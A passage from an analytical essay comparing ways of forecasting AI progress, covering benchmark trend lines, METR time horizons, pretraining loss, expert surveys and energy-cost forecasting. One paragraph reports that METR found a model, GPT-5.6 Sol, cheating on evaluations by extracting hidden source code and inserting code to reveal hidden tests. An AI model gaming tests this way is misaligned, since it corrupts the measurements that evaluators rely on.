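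Outsiders can still measure released models without access to the companies. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) ran out-of-sample tests on public scores. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. But the analysis mostly concerned the change that began in 2024.

The change that METR reported was much less clear in public data. From the start of 2026 to September, the top score on Epoch AI's public index rose at a rate of about 13 points a year, slightly slower than the trend since 2024. Anthropic could have doubled its own pace without raising the top score much if it was catching up with other developers, or if its strongest models were still unreleased.

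*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the unreleased models make it more likely that the rate of progress has changed lastingly. With public models alone, one could explain Anthropic's scores as a single jump when its Mythos model appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. One of Anthropic's earlier reports on a new model had already put the acceleration in benchmark scores at about 1.7 times. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, Anthropic's published figures were a better guide than Greenblatt's forecast.

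The delay before release also hides more progress as progress speeds up. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, outsiders are behind by almost six months of progress at the old rate. A forecaster can allow for this by dating each model from the day most employees could use it, as METR did, but only if the company publishes that date.

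Companies also choose which figures to publish and when, unlike the statistical agencies that supply economists with most of their hard data. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its work, so it had commercial reasons to care how fast its progress looked. An outside forecaster should treat a company's occasional figures as informative but selected, and give more weight to measures reported on a fixed schedule, because the company can't leave out the bad months. METR's estimate will become easier to check as Anthropic releases the models it was using internally in October. If the doubling is real, those models should score well above the trend line of Anthropic's models from before October 2025 on benchmarks run by outsiders.

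## How well do benchmark trends predict later results?

Forecasters can extend a benchmark trend by fitting a line or curve to past results and continuing it to a later date. They don't need a theory of why AI improves, but they must choose what to measure, what scale to plot it on, when to start the line, and how wide to draw the uncertainty band. The starting date has caused most of the recent trouble, because AI began to improve faster in 2024 and forecasters didn't know whether the faster pace would last.

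### The scale and the starting date

A percentage score can't go above 100, so a straight line through such scores sooner or later gives an impossible forecast. Forecasters get round this by converting the score p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Steady progress in log-odds produces an S-shaped (logistic) curve of scores, which climbs slowly near 0%, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

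On the log-odds scale, a rise from 2% to 4% (0.71) is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81). An AI that scores 2% gets one answer right for every 49 wrong. At 4% it gets one right for every 24 wrong, so its odds roughly double. Going from 10% to 20% changes the odds from one right for every nine wrong to one right for every four wrong, which is slightly more than double. Todd, who at first measured such gains in percentage points, reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting this and one other mistake by the end of 2025.

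On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the best score was 2% in November 2024, 24% after OpenAI announced o3 that December, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Suppose a forecaster then wanted to predict the score for September 2026, about 0.7 years later. Since o3, the log-odds of the best score had risen from −1.15 to −0.38 in a little over a year, or about 0.75 a year. If that rate continued, they would rise by another 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.53 to 0.15, or a score of 54%. The table compares this with the forecasts from other choices.

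| Line starts | Straight line through the scores | Straight line through the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| After o3 (24%) | 52% | 54% |
| Before o3 (2%) | 66% | 87% |

The best score had reached 94% by September. Starting the trend line a few weeks earlier would have raised the log-odds forecast by 33 points and brought it much closer to the actual score. But a forecaster at the end of 2025 had no obvious reason to prefer the earlier start, because it counts o3's jump, which OpenAI announced on a single day, as part of the normal pace.

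A forecaster also cannot estimate the error of a line drawn through only two scores. With more scores, the forecaster can measure how far they scatter around the line and use that to draw an error band, as Epoch AI did for its capabilities index. The band assumes that the slope stays constant, so it reflects the noise around one trend and gives little information about the chance that the trend will change.

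### How METR measures a time horizon

Time horizons have no maximum value, which makes them attractive for long forecasts. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes how METR calculates them. METR first records how long human experts take to complete software tasks. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and estimates how the AI's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%.

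The curve in the middle step is again logistic, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × (ln H − ln t)

Here p is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% horizon. For example, a hypothetical AI with a 50% horizon of 5 hours and a β of 0.86 would succeed on 95% of ten-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 20-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be one hour. These times are how long the tasks take people, and the AI may finish much sooner.

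METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic scale and express the slope as a doubling time. In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The human completion times are a weak point in METR's time horizons, because METR averages the successful attempts at each task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts, and tasks that no human finished. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the slope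 of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and might change the slope.

The shape of the curve is also open to question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. The analysis found that difficulty hardly rises with length for tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

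Models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so their time horizons probably grew faster than their ability over those two years. METR estimates a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. The easy stretch can't explain the later growth, which was all above 30 minutes. The horizon doubled about every 97 days between Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated at roughly 12 hours about a year later.

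### Faster doubling under version 1.1

In January 2026 METR revised its task suite, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The recent trend got faster:

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
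|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of this speed-up comes from the change in tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and so measure something slightly different. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, just below the old suite's estimate of 165.

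In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that after the revision, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. They cited the new suite, the latest models and a closer look at the older data. Both figures are close to METR's estimate for the trend since 2023 (4.3 months) and well above its estimate for the trend since 2024 (2.9 months), so the forecasters still had to choose between starting dates.

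Kokotajlo expects AI to be able to take over coding at a company like Anthropic when its 80% horizon reaches about one working year (2,000 hours). According to Todd, that horizon reached 3 hours in April 2026. Getting from 3 hours to 2,000 takes 9.4 doublings, or about 3 years if the doubling time is 4 months and about 4 years and 4 months if it is 5.5 months. Kokotajlo's median date, mid-2028, is earlier than either pace implies, presumably because the group's model lets growth speed up as AI helps with research. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the trend has flaws but call it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

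### The longest tasks

Estimates for the newest models rest on few tasks. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Adding long tasks still narrowed the intervals around the estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the upper bound fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. That estimate is now 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

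METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR corrected this to about 12 hours in March 2026 after finding a mistake in how it fitted the curve. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 12-hour figure should not be taken literally because there are few very long tasks and METR often guessed how long tasks take humans.

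By then the best models failed few of the suite's tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes version 1.1 as nearly saturated. As of October, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 without time horizons, so the public trend line had stopped. In November METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update also reports a METR Capability Index. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on tasks that a computer can check was still exponential.

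### How earlier extensions turned out

The table gives a rough check of the doubling times using METR's figures. It projects forward from one model's horizon at each doubling time and compares the result with METR's estimate for a later model.

| Doubling time | Opus 4.5, forecast from Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4.6, forecast from Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2.6 hours | 7.0 hours |
| 131 days | 4.2 hours | 8.0 hours |
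| 89 days | 8.4 hours | 9.6 hours |
| METR's estimate | 5.3 hours | 12 hours |

Only the seven-month rate was available in early 2025, and it predicted half of Opus 4.5's measured time horizon. METR calculated the faster rates later from data that included Opus 4.5, so their closer match for that model doesn't test how well they predict. All three rates predicted too short a horizon for Opus 4.6. Part of that gap may be noise, because Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours is just inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier.

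Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in projections within a year. Extending Opus 4.5's time horizon to the end of 2026 gives about 22 hours if it doubles every seven months, 45 hours if every 131 days, and 122 hours if every 89 days. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours was only slightly above the lowest of these.

Other extrapolations also underestimated progress. In March 2025 Todd published figures for where the trend would lead by the end of 2026 if it continued. By October 2026, about three were on track and three or four had proved too slow. Most respondents on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the 80% horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it did so eight months early. Todd's forecast of 6 hours still looked on track in October. Almost all of these errors came from doubting that the faster pace would continue.

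### Would the faster pace last?

It was reasonable to doubt the 2024 bend in the METR trend, which could have been chance. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objected that a bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust.

Epoch AI addressed this objection with an out-of-sample test, adding one observation at a time as Bram and Ludvigson did. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity in finite time, and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the results of the following six months. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

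This is good evidence that the bend was real, though splitting the models this way relied on some hindsight. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Two curves that are equally accurate over six months can differ greatly after three years.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, another LessWrong post, argued that the faster growth was temporary. Developers had been quickly raising the compute for reinforcement learning from a low base, and the post predicted that growth would return to its old pace once this compute matched the amount used for pretraining. The speedup would then have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. The argument was sensible, but the faster pace has so far lasted well beyond 2025. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* put growth at tenfold a year, equal to a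 doubling every 3.6 months, and again predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at each company separately and found that the 2024 bend came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no speed-up on the public index that year. Their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, a bend of about the same size. On this reading, large-scale reinforcement learning gave each company one boost, at different times, and the leading edge sped up only once.

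If so, a forecaster who extends Anthropic's recent pace and expects further accelerations from AI-assisted research may be mistaking a delayed version of the 2024 effect for a new one. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and it attributed most of Anthropic's speed-up by October 2026 to AI. But OpenAI's similar jump came before coding agents were much use, which fits poorly with that explanation. After a one-time boost, progress should continue steadily at the new slope, whereas a feedback loop should keep making the slope steeper.

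### Pretraining loss

Another series, based on pretraining loss, bent even more sharply in 2026. Pretraining loss is the error that scaling laws describe, and it can be calculated for any base model (a model before reinforcement learning). It is measured on text the model has not seen, using the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

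In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend, in which loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months to November (0.12) than in the four years before (0.09). Depending on the fit, the later rate is about four to ten times the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

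OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a shared yardstick for limits on AI development, but OpenAI's own record suggests that loss is a poor basis for forecasting progress in ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A forecaster who had followed only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025.

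In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Loss fell much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a change in trend at that time. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a note that Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use long answers, and both indexes let a model write as much as it needs. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of long answers up to 2025 and mainly from better base models since. This explanation is plausible but untested, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

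The sharp fall may also be a one-time catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If so, extending the new slope into 2027 would count again the gains from a backlog that OpenAI has already used up. Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, gives this reading some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

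The measurements are also a concern. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's test sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the published figures don't correct for this, each larger token would be harder to predict, which would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the bend.

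*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) is Anthropic's main reply to Pachocki. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit because it does not account for reinforcement learning, developers could game it, and a cap would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Gaming is less of a problem for forecasters while nothing depends on a model's loss. Loss would be most useful to them as a leading indicator, because a company pretrains a model before refining it. If it works that way, the sharp fall in loss in 2026 should be followed by faster gains on the capability indexes in 2027.

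### Saturation, leaked answers and cheating

As scores near a benchmark's ceiling, small errors in the test matter more. On a test of 100 questions, going from 94 to 96 right answers is as large a step in log-odds as going from 50 to about 60, so two badly written questions can distort the trend. Test makers respond by adding harder tasks, but changing the tasks can also change the trend. Version 1.1 of METR's test shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, and not all of that change came from AI progress.

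Contamination means that answers, or ideas close to them, were already in a model's training data. 4o4 AI's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* describes this problem in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it is hard to tell whether an AI agent came up with an improvement or reproduced it from its training data. It helps to use private test material, such as OpenAI's sample of its own code, but outsiders can't repeat measurements that use it.

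Developers can also train for the kind of task that a benchmark contains. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and most of the measures on which progress sped up are in those fields. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, a machine learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for much. However, the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a modest change. This kind of training does little harm to forecasts of the benchmark score itself, since developers will presumably keep doing it, but it can mislead people who treat the score as a measure of general ability.

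Models have also begun to cheat on tests. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it added code to its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts, so there was no single figure to add to the trend.

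### Test scores and useful work

An accurate forecast of a benchmark score can still mislead about what AI can do at work. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject about half of the fixes by recent AI agents that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. If that rate applied to the best score at the end of 2025, 80.9%, maintainers would accept only about 40% of the agent's fixes. METR adds that human feedback or better prompting might close some of the gap.

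The gap is wider on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from clearly below it for models a year earlier. Two ratings are too few to show a trend, however, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

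Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the whole time-horizon trend is misleading. OpenAI and Google have published the length of tasks their models can complete in the companies' own work. Naam compared these figures with horizons estimated from the same models' scores on Epoch AI's index. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

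Forecasters could correct for a fixed gap of that size by adding a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work followed the same trend, it would run 22 months behind the benchmark at a doubling time of 131 days. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Four months is a short record, and the kind of work that staff give to AI may have changed over that time. The benchmark figures were also converted from another test, because METR had published no horizons for several of the newest models.

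## Which does better when both answer the same question?

Survey medians and trend lines have both tended to underestimate AI progress since 2024. Ranking them requires a question that both answered on the same date with the same information. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports Grace's first survey of researchers, mentions a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It gives two reasons to hope that experts do better in AI. Progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been "impressively regular" over long periods, and a group's combined forecast usually beats that of a random member. The first reason supports trend lines at least as well as it supports experts, since anyone can extend a regular trend.

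### The 2022 tournament

The best direct comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, in which experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated spending on AI training. From June to October, the 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts because it wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

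By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four of these were about AI performance, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome. The figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
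| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the experts came closer on all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities would give the experts a product about 65 times the superforecasters'. But all four outcomes followed from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the table shows something closer to one forecasting error than to four separate ones.

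Over the whole tournament, superforecasters' accuracy was nearly identical to that of experts answering within their own fields, and only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most and least accurate groups of participants. This is partly because superforecasters expected less change than experts in both AI and climate technology, which hurt them on AI but helped them on climate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

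Machine learning researchers seem to have learned from experience faster than superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues report that in Jacob Steinhardt's contest on benchmark scores, the researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

### Two simple rules

The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules. The no-change rule forecasts that a quantity will keep its latest value, and the trend rule forecasts that it will keep changing at its recent rate. For a series that went 40, 46, 52, the no-change forecast of the next value is 52 and the trend forecast is 58.

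Individual forecasters did not beat either the no-change rule or the trend rule. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile. Taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals, but the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

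The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly. A person who gives a 5% chance to an event that never occurs scores worse than a rule that in effect gives it 0%. Results on such questions are weak evidence of how people compare with rules on a fast-moving subject.

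The institute's summary scores the rules over all 38 questions together, but the no-change rule must have failed on the four AI outcomes. All three benchmark scores rose, and an AI reached an Olympiad standard that none had met in 2022. The trend rule is harder to judge because it needs a series of past values, which existed for the benchmarks but not for the Olympiad gold medal.

Questions about the inputs to AI did have past data, and extrapolating it did better than either group. Extending the past growth in training costs would have come close to the measured figure. For algorithmic efficiency, *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the participants' answers with Epoch AI's estimates from past data. Converted to yearly multiples, the superforecasters' forecasts were 1.2 to 1.6 and the experts' were 1.4 to 1.7. Epoch AI's range was 1.6 to 4.5, and its current best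 guess, which also counts better training data, is ten. The experts were again closer than the superforecasters, but both groups' forecasts were below nearly all of Epoch AI's range.

### The no-change rule on AI benchmarks

AI Digest's survey for 2025 allows a cleaner test, because every question had a starting value and an outcome. The table scores forecasts for the survey's four benchmarks measured in percentages, using the figures Epoch AI reports. The no-change rule starts from the scores after OpenAI announced o3. This favours the rule, because some respondents had answered before the announcement.

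| Benchmark | Miss by no-change rule (points) | Miss by survey median (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| Cybench | 47.0 | 20.0 |
| OSWorld | 48.1 | 12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 16.7 | 0.7 |
| Average | 30.2 | 10.1 |

The survey's average error was a third of the rule's. The survey was also closer on RE-Bench, whose scores are not percentages, with an error of 0.03 against the rule's 0.53. The rule was therefore easy to beat on AI benchmarks, although it was hard to beat over the whole tournament.

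That doesn't show that the respondents forecast better than a trend line would have. All five benchmarks came out in 2024, so at the start of 2025 none had a long enough record to fit a reliable line. Many respondents instead borrowed growth rates from older tests, which is still extrapolation but requires judgement about which tests to use. A survey may be most useful when there is so little history, but then nobody can measure how well trend extrapolation would have done.

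Metaculus found a similar result on a larger scale. In its own analysis of AI questions on its site, the crowd's median forecasts "robustly" beat naive predictions, as did a version that gives more weight to forecasters with good records. But naive predictions are easy to beat, and the analysis doesn't show whether the crowd would beat a fitted trend.

### The 80% time horizon in April 2026

Time horizons have a long record, so survey forecasts of them can be compared with a trend. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The institute asked its panel to forecast the longest that would be achieved by the end of the year.

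The trend rule needs one line of arithmetic:

H = 1.5 × 2^(m ÷ d)

Here m is the number of months left, about 8.4, and d is the doubling time in months. A seven-month doubling time, METR's original estimate, allows 1.2 doublings and gives 3.4 hours. A four-month doubling time, which Newsroom America gives for METR's plot before the November update, allows 2.1 doublings and gives 6.4 hours. The tenfold yearly growth estimated in *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives 7.5 hours.

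| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80% time horizon (hours) |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 |
| Public, median | 3.0 |
| Experts, median | 3.4 |
| Seven-month doubling | 3.4 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3.5 |
| Four-month doubling | 6.4 |
| Tenfold growth a year | 7.5 |

Extrapolating the old trend from METR's March 2025 estimate gives the same forecast as the experts' median, without a survey. Solving the equation for d gives an implied doubling time of 7.1 months for experts, 6.9 for superforecasters and 8.4 for the public.

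The answers were soon out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. For the experts' median to be right, the horizon could grow by only 10% in the remaining eight months, a doubling time of almost five years. Nothing in the record since 2019 suggests such a slowdown. The experts' forecast added nothing to the older trend, which was itself too slow.

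Part of the miss came from the starting figure rather than the growth rate. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, so systems better than the 1.5-hour one may already have existed when panelists read the question. Starting from 3.1 hours on 8 May, the seven-month rule gives 6.7 hours by the end of the year and the four-month rule gives 12. Correcting the starting figure raises the seven-month forecast by 3.3 hours, slightly more than keeping the old figure and switching to the four-month rule does. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may not measure a model until some time after release and that it skips some models, so a forecaster who extends the latest published value is often starting from an outdated one.

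Whether the faster trend was visible in April depended on which horizons a panelist looked at. METR had put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). A rise to 1.5 hours by 20 April implies a doubling time of about four and a half months. But METR measured the 25 minutes on its old set of tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 55% longer on the new set, and if its 80% horizon rose by the same share, the doubling time becomes about seven months. A panelist who looked only at 80% horizons could reasonably have settled on the slow rate. One who looked at METR's January estimates for 50% horizons, which show doubling every 131 days since 2023, would have had good reason to give a higher forecast.

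Higher forecasts could also be wrong. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the accelerating curve in the *AI 2027* scenario put the horizon at about 4 hours by the end of 2025. METR had measured only 3.1 hours by the following May. The scenario's forecast was too high because it assumed growth would speed up a great deal, whereas the forecast that was too low assumed no speed-up at all.

The final answer for 2026 is uncertain because of the measurements as well as the models. METR could not settle on a single horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated so often, and the tasks in the update by Kinniment and colleagues differ from those behind the 1.5-hour baseline. The measurements are also noisy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. That is 3.6 doublings wide, while the four-month and seven-month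 rules differ by only 0.9 doublings by the end of the year. The 80% horizon is probably steadier because it falls among shorter tasks, of which METR has more, but a single measurement of it would still be weak evidence about which rule is right.

### Where the experts did depart from the trend

In the same survey, the median expert predicted that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 2037.

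Getting from 1.5 hours to 8 takes 2.4 doublings. At the seven-month trend that takes 17 months, which points to September 2027, and the four-month trend points to February 2027. The experts' date of 2030 is later than both. Their forecast for the end of 2026 left 1.2 doublings to go. If their 2030 means the middle of that year, they expected those doublings to take three and a half years, or almost three years each. That is about five times slower than the growth they expected during 2026.

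Such an answer is defensible. Growth in compute might slow, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that it will from about 2028, and METR might struggle to measure horizons that long. Or panelists may have reasoned differently about a date than about a number, as researchers seem to do when they give years instead of probabilities for HLMI. This question is a much better test of the experts than the one about the end of 2026, because their forecast differs from the trend by more than two years and the outcome will show whether their doubts about the trend were justified. Even under the seven-month rule, the horizon would pass eight hours by about February 2027, starting from the 3.1 hours that METR measured in May.

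### Forecasts of energy costs

Energy researchers have already compared the two methods against known outcomes. They have long used expert elicitation, in which specialists give a range of probabilities for a technology's future cost, alongside models fitted to past costs. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) took six technologies for which both kinds of forecast existed, made forecasts from various past years, and compared them with the costs observed in 2019.

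The models used one of two rules. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

c = a × Q^(−b)

Here c is the cost of a unit, Q is everything produced so far, a is a constant, and b sets the speed of learning. With b = 0.32, each doubling of Q cuts the cost by about 20%. If Q doubles every two years, the cost falls about 11% a year, so the two laws give the same forecast until growth in production changes. AI forecasters face the same choice between extending a trend over time and extending it over compute.

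The models did better than the experts on both measures that Meng and colleagues used. The models' ranges captured the 2019 costs more often, and their medians were closer. But every kind of forecast underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. The researchers think this was probably because government policies and market forces altered the whole energy sector. The trend lines could not include a change that had not yet happened, and the experts did not foresee it.

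Meng and colleagues also made 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, and the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. The experts seem overconfident, since even the models had underestimated progress, but nobody can check this until 2030.

Fear of looking foolish may lead experts to forecast too little change, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Energy researcher Ajay Gambhir says in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though solar power has done it. AI researchers could have faced the same pressure in 2022 if they had forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad within three years. But this pressure should matter less in anonymous surveys, and superforecasters, who have less of a professional reputation in AI to protect,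 underestimated progress even more than the experts did.

The energy result only partly applies to AI. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the researchers caution that they studied one period and technologies whose costs tend to move together. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made the opposite error with younger technologies. They were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and carbon capture, which had little production history on which to base a trend.

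*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a way to forecast the cost of a new technology that lacks a cost history. Experts do poorly when asked directly for that cost, but they judge the technology's design more reliably, including how complex it is and how much each installation needs customising. Sievert and colleagues (2024) collected such ratings and used them to choose a learning rate from those of older technologies. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. Wide ranges overlap easily, so this is a lenient test, but it suggests that the experts had real knowledge that asking directly for costs does not draw out well.

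Choices that seem neutral can also change a fitted model's forecasts. *The structure of technological learning* shows this for electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water. A forecaster can assume that a lesson learned in one country lowers costs everywhere or only there, and can fit one learning curve to the whole plant or a separate one to each part. Defensible versions of the model gave materially different projections even with the same learning rate. METR's choice of where to start its trend line has the same effect on forecasts of AI.

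### Why nobody can run the economists' regression yet

Economists use an encompassing regression to estimate λ, the weight a survey deserves when combined with a trend forecast. For the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, the experts and the seven-month rule differ by less than a tenth of an hour, so no outcome would help estimate λ. The experts and the four-month rule differ by 3 hours. If the horizon were 6 hours at the end of the year, as Todd forecast, λ for that single question would be about 0.13.

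A single question proves nothing, of course. The standard error of λ shows how many would be needed. If the survey and the trend typically differ by d, and outcomes scatter by σ for reasons that neither captures, then with n independent outcomes

standard error of λ = σ ÷ (d × √n)

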